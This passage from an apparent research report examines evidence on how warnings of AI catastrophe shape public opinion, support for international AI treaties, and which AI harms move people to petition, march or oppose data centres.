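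By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. Readers of the hopeful article found regulation more likely to be effective and the article more credible, and people who held these views supported regulation more. This fits Witte's theory. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

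The frightening article offered no remedy and still increased support for regulation, which counts against the idea that warnings of extinction simply make people turn away. But the student tested many outcomes without firm predictions and urges caution about the results. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could have made the difference. Emotions can't be assigned at random either, so frightened readers may have been more supportive of a pause partly because people who already wanted one were easier to frighten.

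Both experiments probably overstate what the same warnings do in ordinary life. Participants were expected to read the warnings, whereas people at home can scroll past them. In experiments with US political television, Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found that partisan programmes had less effect when viewers could watch something else. Participants also answered right after reading, before any effect could fade. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where a Texas campaign's television advertisements ran in 2006, and found strong effects that mostly disappeared within about a week.

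The experiments may understate the media's influence. The control groups had also lived through the warnings of 2023, so the comparison measures only what one more warning adds. The first warnings people heard may have changed opinion more. Repeated warnings could also build on one another, which can't be measured when participants read only one.

The more important limitation for the mobilisation gap is that the main results concern beliefs about risk, and most voters who already think extinction is likely still rank other issues above AI. In the Oxford experiment, readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were more likely to say they would look for information about AI risk and talk about it in the next six months, but these effects were small, and nobody checked whether they did.

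### Who gives the warning

Until recently, the people who run AI companies appeared in the news mainly as promoters of AI. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Some leaders also get far more attention than others. Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 for its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, and Dario Amodei 4%, though Amodei's company, Anthropic, presents itself as the more safety-minded one.

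The heads of AI laboratories who now want a slower pace might be unusually persuasive, because they appear to be arguing against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues found that even a convicted criminal could persuade people when he argued for giving prosecutors more power. But many people may not believe that the laboratory heads are arguing against their own interests. Critics often say that talk of existential risk serves technology companies, for instance by making their products sound immensely powerful. Most Americans already had little confidence in these companies.

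A trusted messenger may not matter for long either. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. They attributed one article, which argued that nuclear-powered submarines were feasible, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument and forgot who had made it.

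Polls so far show no sign that the laboratory heads have changed many minds. Reuters/Ipsos found about as much fear for humanity's future after their calls for a slower pace as a year earlier. A better test would give people the same warning, randomly attributed to a laboratory head, an independent scientist or a politician, and ask them again a month later. The source might matter most when the message is most frightening, since the Oxford student's readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one.

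### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Critics have since made similar objections. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the existential warnings of 2023 an ideological distraction.

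*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction even if it is improbable, but it does not answer the charge of distraction, because discussing one real danger could still displace discussion of another.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens in people's minds. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed ratings of AI's immediate harms, compared with no headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

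| Rating of immediate harms | Fieldwork in 2024 | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
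| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the first is statistically clear. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that warnings of extinction do not generally make people forget about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

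The result for impact in May is the exception. It narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and only because of the correction for multiple comparisons. That correction guards against claiming effects that are not there, but it also makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect. The larger study in June did not reproduce the fall seen in May. Its figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Half of the participants in May were British and none in June were, so the results might differ because British readers react differently. The question may also be a poor measure, because people rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of misinformation or bias.

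*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, overstates the study's findings when it says they show that the claim that long-term risks distract from present harms is simply untrue. Hoes says more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured how worried people are, but warnings could still crowd out attention to present harms. People can pay less attention to a problem without worrying less about it, as happened with climate change during the pandemic.

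Existential risk has also taken up too little of the limited space in the news to displace much other coverage. In the 27-country count, economic harm appeared in more than three times as many articles as existential risk, and discrimination in almost twice as many. These figures are averages over almost three years, so extinction could still have dominated coverage in some weeks, such as those around the 2023 letters.

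The objection is most plausible when applied to government attention and donor money. Concern about existential risk reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament within months in 2023, and ministers' time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that people in poorer countries may suffer because of rich countries' priorities, since disinformation had already done damage in places such as Kenya before today's chatbots existed. Surveys of Americans and Britons cannot settle this. That would require comparing what governments and donors spent on present harms before and after they took up existential risk.

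## Support for international agreements on AI

Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe want an international treaty, because a law passed in one country does not bind laboratories in another. In the first half of 2026, one survey found 77% of Americans in favour of such a treaty, while another found only 51% of voters in favour of coordinating with other countries. Most of the gap comes from how the pollsters asked the question. Both surveys took place before the incidents of July to September.

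### Why one survey found 77% and another 51%

In a survey of 2,509 US adults conducted between 11 and 26 February by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026), 77% said the United States should work with other nations to create a treaty regulating large-scale AI programs. Support was 82% among Democrats and 78% among Republicans, so it must have been lower among independents. Overall, 79% supported a treaty banning weapons that can fire on targets without a direct human command. In May and June, the programme put the same proposals to 19,564 people in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In every state and district, at least 70% of respondents and at least 63% of Republicans supported the treaty on large-scale AI.

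In the Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, 51% favoured coordinating with other countries on AI and 49% favoured acting independently, a difference within the three-point margin of error. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone, about six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, and independents split evenly. But 80% of all voters surveyed said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. At least 29% must therefore hold this view and also want the United States to act alone.

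People in the Maryland survey could support a treaty without giving anything up, whereas Fox News asked voters to choose between acting alone and working with other countries. If Republicans in the two surveys hold the same views, at least 38% of them would accept a treaty but prefer to act alone (78% + 60% − 100%).

The samples also differ, since Fox News used a random sample and the Maryland programme used panels of volunteers. This may explain part of the 26-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because volunteers and people in random samples have given similar answers about regulation in general.

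The Maryland programme often briefs people before asking for their views, which could explain its high figures. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) briefed 1,202 adults on AI's uses and dangers between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Participants read that some experts feared AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that others thought this exaggerated. They then judged five arguments for and five against requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass tests. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. When then asked for their decision, 79% supported the tests.

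People in the states and districts had much less to read in 2026. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), the questions on AI came after 36 on other topics and began with a brief remark that there was debate about whether and how much to regulate it. Support for compulsory tests of new programs still ranged from 71% to 85% across these places, about the same as in the briefed group. So the briefing does not seem to have caused the high support for tests, and there is no obvious reason why treaties would be different.

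Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has also been fairly steady. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) found that 81% of 3,610 registered voters favoured one in February 2024, when the proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban. The Program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found 74% in favour in the summer of 2025, when the proposal had a United Nations agency enforce it.

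The agreement between the parties is less surprising given that the programme chose its 2026 proposals because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. Americans also tend to approve of treaties when asked about them one at a time. The Chicago Council's *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*, published soon after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, tested support for four agreements, including a hypothetical limit on military AI, and found majorities in both parties for three of them.

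### National or international rules in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) more thoroughly tested whether people prefer national or international rules. The two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each.

Respondents took part in a conjoint experiment, in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can calculate how much each feature affects their choices. The proposals varied in purpose (strengthening people's safety or innovation in AI), maker (government authorities or technology firms) and scope (national or international). Respondents saw three pairs of proposals on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare, and read a short account of the benefits and risks before each set. They chose one proposal from each pair and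 rated both from 1 to 7.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal. Results marked "unclear" are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
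| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (unclear) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (unclear) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 (unclear) | +1.6 (unclear) | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 (unclear) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

The purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as whether they were national or international. The 2.9 points in the last row slightly understate the preference for international rules, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals were national or both were international. When one was national and the other international, people chose the international one about 53% of the time. The equivalent figure for safety is about 61%.

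Americans had almost no preference between national and international rules, similar to the tie Fox News found five months later. Across the seven countries, respondents on average rated even proposals with the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale. People tend to approve of international rules when they aren't comparing them with national ones, but they approve of national rules too. This helps to explain why the Maryland survey's results look so different.

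Germans and Britons leaned towards international rules and cared more about safety than the other publics surveyed. China was the only country surveyed where people preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the Chinese and American publics are less attracted to shared rules because their countries lead in AI. If so, support is weakest in the two countries whose participation in a treaty would matter most. However, people in an authoritarian state such as China might hesitate to tell a pollster that they want other countries to help write the rules.

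The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that the Chinese students it surveyed leaned towards thinking that AI could be safe only if China and the United States worked together. About 26% thought AI would develop safely whatever the two countries did. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, so fear of extinction is unlikely to be their main reason for favouring cooperation.

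The figures for Britain, India and South Africa are the least certain because few people with little education took part there, and the researchers gave some of them more than 16 times the average weight to compensate. About 39% of all participants failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which emphasises innovation, self-regulation and national freedom of action, conflicts with what Americans want. Their results support this conclusion strongly on innovation and more weakly on self-regulation, but not on national freedom of action, since Americans were as likely to choose national rules as international ones.

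### Whether warnings raise support for global rules

The experiments on catastrophe warnings discussed earlier measured beliefs about risk and support for domestic regulation. Few experiments have tested whether such warnings change support for global governance, and the available evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect.

Lundgren and Tallberg provide some indirect evidence. Before the experiment, respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and said how predictable its consequences were. To measure internationalism, the researchers asked whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. During the survey, respondents said whether AI would affect them personally for better or worse. The researchers compared respondents above and below the midpoint of each scale.

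People who considered AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them, preferred safety more strongly. Seeing AI as risky made less difference to whether they wanted national or international rules, and internationalism mattered more for that choice. Internationalists clearly preferred international rules, while people who put sovereignty first had almost no preference. Left-right ideology made little difference. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI may therefore demand more safety but still expect their own government to provide it.

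People who saw AI as risky were also very slightly less internationalist (a correlation of −0.09). The researchers did not experimentally increase anyone's fear of AI, so these comparisons cannot show how a warning would affect people's views.

The kind of danger may affect support for international rules more than how great the danger seems. International rules had an advantage of 5.0 points when the subject was warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. People may reasonably think that one country cannot control weapons alone. But the introduction to the warfare questions mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, while the other two mentioned nothing international, so the wording could explain part of the difference.

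The most direct test is older. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey experiment from 2018 that compared a message about racing China with two about shared danger. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
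- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the messages did little to change these views, except that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. That article had no comparable effect on support for cooperation.

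The warning of catastrophe made people less keen on racing but not much keener on working with the rival. Even the first result is fragile, because the article quoting Hawking also warned of catastrophic war and did not have the same effect. The difference could be due to the messenger or to the more hopeful message. The experiment also predates ChatGPT and concerned a war between two countries, not AI escaping human control. All participants had already read about an arms race, so it could not show how people respond when they hear only about a shared danger.

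A much smaller experiment suggests a stronger effect, but it measured expectations of cooperation rather than support for it. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 readers of the forum LessWrong estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. On average, they put the probability that the two countries would ever jointly pause AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference.

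Polls about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction don't settle whether the public supports international agreements. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, but a person can call preventing extinction a global priority and still think each country should deal with the danger through its own laws.

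The belief that fear encourages cooperation rests largely on theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the more harm governments expect from uncontrolled AI, the stronger their self-interest in agreeing to a moratorium. It cites growing public concern as a sign that the world is moving this way, but acknowledges that concern does not necessarily change policy. This argument about governments' incentives is plausible, but it does not show that frightened citizens want a treaty.

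Other people worry that talk of a race has the opposite effect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that such language makes cooperation look like conceding an advantage. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, however, the article about staying ahead of China barely changed people's views. Talk of a race may influence politicians more than the public, or it may already have influenced the public so much that one more article adds little.

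### If rivals stay out or growth suffers

The Maryland survey did not test whether people would support an AI treaty that China rejects, or one that slows their own country's economy. Its question about large-scale AI referred to "other nations" without naming them, so people may have assumed that China would join. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary membership or cost either.

Americans care about the AI rivalry with China. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND surveyed 2,000 people in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. People who knew more about AI thought US leadership more important but were no more worried about China, which suggests that the worry has more to do with China than with AI. RAND concludes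 that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win, but it did not ask what people would give up for US leadership.

Pollsters who ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China usually find that more choose safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a similar result, although a coalition of artists and other creative workers who want limits on AI sponsored the poll. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which had no such sponsor, also had a similar result.

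These questions are in one way a harder test of support than a question about a treaty, because the rules they describe might let China get ahead. A treaty that also bound China should reduce the United States' lead less, so people who accept these rules ought to accept a treaty too, unless they distrust the treaty itself. Many probably do, since Fox News found that almost half of voters want the United States to act alone. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people's average estimate of the chance of US-Chinese cooperation was no higher than 48% for any of five AI problems, and was 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

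The closest experimental evidence on reciprocity comes from Michael Horowitz, who found in 2016 that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them. He did not ask about a treaty, but support for a ban would probably also fall if China refused to join.

Climate research gives a more mixed picture. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred climate agreements that cost less and included more countries. But a year later Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported from surveys in 26 countries that few people wanted their own country to raise or lower its emissions in response to what others did. AI probably resembles weapons more than emissions in this respect. A country that cuts emissions alone bears a cost, but one that holds back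 AI alone might also fear that a rival will use the lead against it.

Criticism from opponents could also reduce support for an AI treaty. Stephen Herzog and colleagues reported in 2022 that most Americans supported the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, but that criticism of the treaty reduced this support. An AI treaty would face similar criticism during ratification, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If Republican voters came to see the treaty as a choice between shared rules and national independence, their answers to the Fox News poll would be a better guide than the 78% who told the Maryland programme they were in favour.

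## Which AI issues get people to act

Researchers have started to test which of AI's harms will get people to sign a petition, write to a representative or join a march, all of which take more effort than telling a pollster that AI needs a treaty. In the two studies that compared harms, extinction came last. Outside the experiments, Americans seem to have campaigned much more against data centres than against dangerous AI systems. Almost all of this evidence predates the incidents of July to September 2026.

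### A British trial of AI's harms

Social Change Lab, the British organisation that asked donors to fund research on the mobilisation gap, has since tested messages on 3,467 British adults. It preregistered the trial, committing to an analysis before collecting the data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups, had them read about harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a technology entrepreneur, reports four of the results as index scores.

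| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The trial is dated March 2026, but some of the fieldwork was probably done around January. The researchers noticed that participants' written answers showed more anger about child safety in the week when outcry peaked over Grok, a chatbot that people were using to make fake intimate images.

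The post does not explain how the index works, so a score of 14 could mean very different things. The top score of 100 suggests that Social Change Lab set the most mobilising harm at 100 and scaled the others to it. If zero represents a control group that read about no harms, reading about extinction had 14% of the effect of reading about environmental damage. For example, if 22% of the control group and 29% of people who read about environmental damage signed a petition, a score of 14 would mean that about 23% of people who read about extinction signed, only one percentage point more than the control group.

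But the index may not compare results with a control group. Researchers often combine several measures by giving the lowest result on each a 0 and the highest a 100, then taking the average. Extinction would score 14 if it came last on most measures and slightly higher on the rest. The real gaps could then be tiny. If 30% signed after reading about the environment and 28% after reading about extinction, the two harms would still be at opposite ends of the index. The score is good evidence that extinction came last, but it does not establish how many people a warning of extinction would move to act.

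Chance could also explain some of the ranking. Social Change Lab planned to divide participants into eight groups, according to the original funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and two groups' petition-signing rates would have to differ by about six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

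More than a quarter of all participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is almost three times as many as joined the London march of February 2026. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but these people had just read about AI's dangers and had a petition in front of them. The overall figure also doesn't measure how many would have signed without reading anything.

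According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for. Anger may not cause the action, though, since people already inclined to campaign may also get angry more easily.

The exact scores may be wrong because the post is unreliable on other research. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two Seismic employees co-wrote, describes this concern as steady at around 60% in various polls. The trial's size and main lesson are more certain. Safe to Say, a service that tests campaign messages on simulated audiences, gives the same number of participants in *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* and also concludes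 that caring about a harm is different from being willing to act on it.

### Choosing the best and worst message

The American study in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* used maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, drawn at random from a set of 18. Participants picked the messages that would most and least motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person did this 15 times and saw each message about three times.

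The method prevents people from rating every message highly, as many do when they can. A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. A message shown 100 times and picked as best 40 times and worst 15 times would score 0.25. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 average about zero, however motivating the messages are.

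The ranking therefore cannot show that anyone would act. People who would gladly sign petitions about both jobs and extinction, but are slightly keener on jobs, would give the same answers as people who would never sign anything but find jobs slightly more interesting than extinction.

The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages each. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people were more likely to pick those about inequality, mental health and extinction as the worst. The theme mattered more than how the message presented it. For jobs and children, describing a risk worked better than saying that many others agreed or telling an emotional story.

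Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which was zero without it. Extinction might also have done better with different messages. According to the paper's abstract, extinction performed worst across all demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

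The British and American studies seem to disagree about jobs, which came first in one and well behind the environment in the other.

| | Social Change Lab | *From Catastrophic to Concrete* |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Britain | United States |
| Participants | 3,467 | 1,063 |
| Measure | Willingness to act after reading, plus a real petition | Choice of most and least motivating message |
| Environment | 100, highest | Not tested |
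| Jobs | 58 | Highest |
| Children | Not tested separately | Second |
| Extinction | 14, lowest | Lowest |

Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because they tested different issues. The American study did not offer the environment as an option, and the British trial did not test harm to children separately. Both compared job losses with extinction, and job losses did better in each. Messages about job losses may still be less effective at getting people to act than these comparisons suggest, since participants in Seismic's focus groups rarely saw the risk to their jobs as a political matter.

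People are also poor judges of what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate study in which people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them. When Ganga Shreedhar and colleagues tested messages on 350,000 people on Facebook, urgent messages that told people what to do, paired with pictures of flooding, worked better. The study was not about AI, and engaging with a post takes little effort, but the result is still a good reason to trust a real petition more than people's own predictions.

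### Getting sympathisers to sign

The best evidence on real petitions comes from an experiment in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign them (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*). The researchers recruited British adults through the website Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of eight petitions. Most talked to a chatbot that argued for the petition, while a control group talked to one about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

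The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (18 to 23 September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (5 to 17 March 2026). Six of the eight petitions were the same in both studies, but the second used newer AI models and different methods of persuasion.

The second study compared eight methods. Giving people facts about the issue changed their attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the methods raised it by 23.7. There was no significant correlation between how much a method changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced.

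The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that the argument that convinces the most people can differ from the one that gets the most signatures. It does not show that a person who changes their mind is no more likely to sign, because it compared groups of participants, not individuals. The first study compared only 15 groups, which is too few to rule out a correlation as strong as about 0.5, and the second compared only eight.

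The effect on attitudes was mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the effect on signing was mostly among people who already did. The effect on signing is encouraging for anyone who hopes to mobilise a quiet majority, because that majority consists of sympathisers who have never acted. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, so a campaign would have many sympathisers to ask.

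It is less certain that people would respond as readily to an AI petition. The petitions covered subjects such as child poverty, asylum seekers and the treatment of pigs, and only one, against facial recognition, related to AI. Participants were also paid to have the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty outside a study is getting people's attention. Signing a petition takes about a minute, and the same methods might be much less effective at getting people to join a march.

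### The people most likely to take part

Campaigners do not need to reach everyone. The Seismic Foundation used its June 2025 survey in five countries to look for groups who worry about AI and are unusually active in politics. People placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 sliding scales. Seismic used statistical methods to combine related answers into a few scores, then sort people with similar scores into 20 segments. It picked out five segments, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concentrates on two of them.

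The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, often have mid-level office jobs and protest much more than average. They use AI enthusiastically and trust it with tasks such as managing money. They are twice as likely as the average person to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

The "World Guardians" are a segment of about 31 million older, better-off people who worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. In this group, 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare and 49% about it replacing human relationships. 60% say there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

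Together the two segments make up roughly a tenth of the adults in these countries, which is a lot of people for a campaign to start with. But people who march about the climate or wages may not march about AI. The boundaries between segments also depend on the method, which assigns each person to the closest group even if several fit almost equally well.

The segments suggest that no single message suits everyone who might act. A warning about office jobs should appeal more to the first group than to the second, whose members mostly feel secure at work. Responses also differed by group in the best-worst test, where messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, and people over 65 with adult children responded most to messages about jobs and children.

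### Data centres and street protests

The largest mobilisation connected with AI is against data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 US states oppose them, and that the number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. According to the post, opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

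These totals may overstate the campaigns' success, because they include delayed projects that could still go ahead. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, listed the two outcomes separately in its first count in 2025, with $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. A few very large projects can also dominate a total in dollars. Project Jupiter, a data centre planned for Doña Ana County in New Mexico, would cost $165 billion, more than all the projects that opponents stalled in 2025 combined. The post also refers to hundreds of thousands of people organising against data centres. With 800 groups, that would mean an average of at least 250 people in each, which seems high for campaigns that often start with a few neighbours.

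Local campaigns against data centres have had results that protests against advanced AI have not. In early 2026, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. Some town meetings on data centres drew so many people that they had to move outdoors.

| Action | Date | Size | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence | From October 2025 | More than 100,000 signatures | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees |
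| Pennsylvania petition | Early 2026 | More than 1,800 signatures | Stop one data centre |
| London march | February 2026 | About 300 people | Several, including support for a pause |
| San Francisco march | 17 September 2026 | Dozens of people | A treaty and a local state of emergency |
| London march | 21 November 2026 | Hundreds of people | Tighter rules |

Signing a petition takes much less effort than spending a day on a march, yet the post treats the contrast between the Pennsylvania petition and the February march as the British trial's finding "written in behaviour". A fairer comparison for the petition is the statement on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. More than 100,000 people have signed it, so many people will sign something about the most extreme dangers of AI. However, they come from all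 over the world, whereas 1,800 people may be a sizeable share of a small town.

The February march was also about more than extinction. An account by the climate group Extinction Rebellion, reposted in *for concern of biocultural regionalists* (Salleh, 2026), put the turnout at nearly 300 and named five organisers, including PauseAI's British branch, Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise. Some of the marchers may have come because of jobs or mental health, so the low turnout is an imperfect measure of how well warnings of extinction work.

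The biggest difference is what people were asking for. Opponents of a data centre can name a building, a date and the few officials who will decide, so each person has a much better chance of affecting the result than someone marching for a treaty. The comparison therefore can't show whether people were drawn by the issue or by a fight they might win. A better test would compare warnings of extinction with a national campaign about data centres' water use, or have people press the same official about different harms.

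Many opponents of data centres object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and damage to the landscape rather than to AI, and would probably object to a warehouse with the same effects. Their opposition may also be negotiable. In a Gallup poll from May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities, but a month later likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred data centres with safeguards to a local ban. Residents of Doña Ana County received flyers promising hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and well-paid jobs if they approved Project Jupiter, and such offers may win over some opponents.

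There are local campaigns about how AI is used. A 2025 Waging Nonviolence article by a member of Social Change Lab describes the case of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The article wrongly cites San Francisco as one of the cities that activists forced to ban the technology by rallying around his arrest. The city had barred its agencies from using it in May 2019, eight months before the arrest. The article argues more soundly that local fights like these, each over a specific harm, had not joined into a movement as climate campaigns once did.

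The summer's incidents do not seem to have changed this. The later marches in San Francisco and London were not on a larger scale than the one in February. Pictures of such events can also be misleading. Transformer describes AI-generated coverage that illustrated a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office with a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs.

### Whether to lead with extinction

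Campaigners disagree about how to use this evidence. One camp wants to start with harms that people already feel and broaden the campaign later. The other wants to tell the public plainly that AI could kill everyone.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the most detailed case for starting with today's harms. It argues that many separate worries can add up to a general demand for regulation, as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy once merged into a single environmental cause. Some rules against today's harms would also help protect against a catastrophe. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require companies to test their chatbots before release, submit to independent audits and protect employees who report problems. Regulators could later use the same powers on systems that might escape human control.

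The LessWrong post offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign for the law drew much of its force from the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram. The act covers far more than that material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots, which shows that a law can expand beyond the case that inspired it. But the additions still concern harm to people who use online services or appear on them, which is a very different problem from controlling an AI system that its makers cannot control. The post calls the link from nearby harms to the most serious dangers its least proven claim.

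ControlAI, a British campaign group, is the main example of the other approach. With three staff, it used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly. This is evidence about how briefed politicians respond, not about what gets the public to act. Parliament has not yet passed an AI bill.

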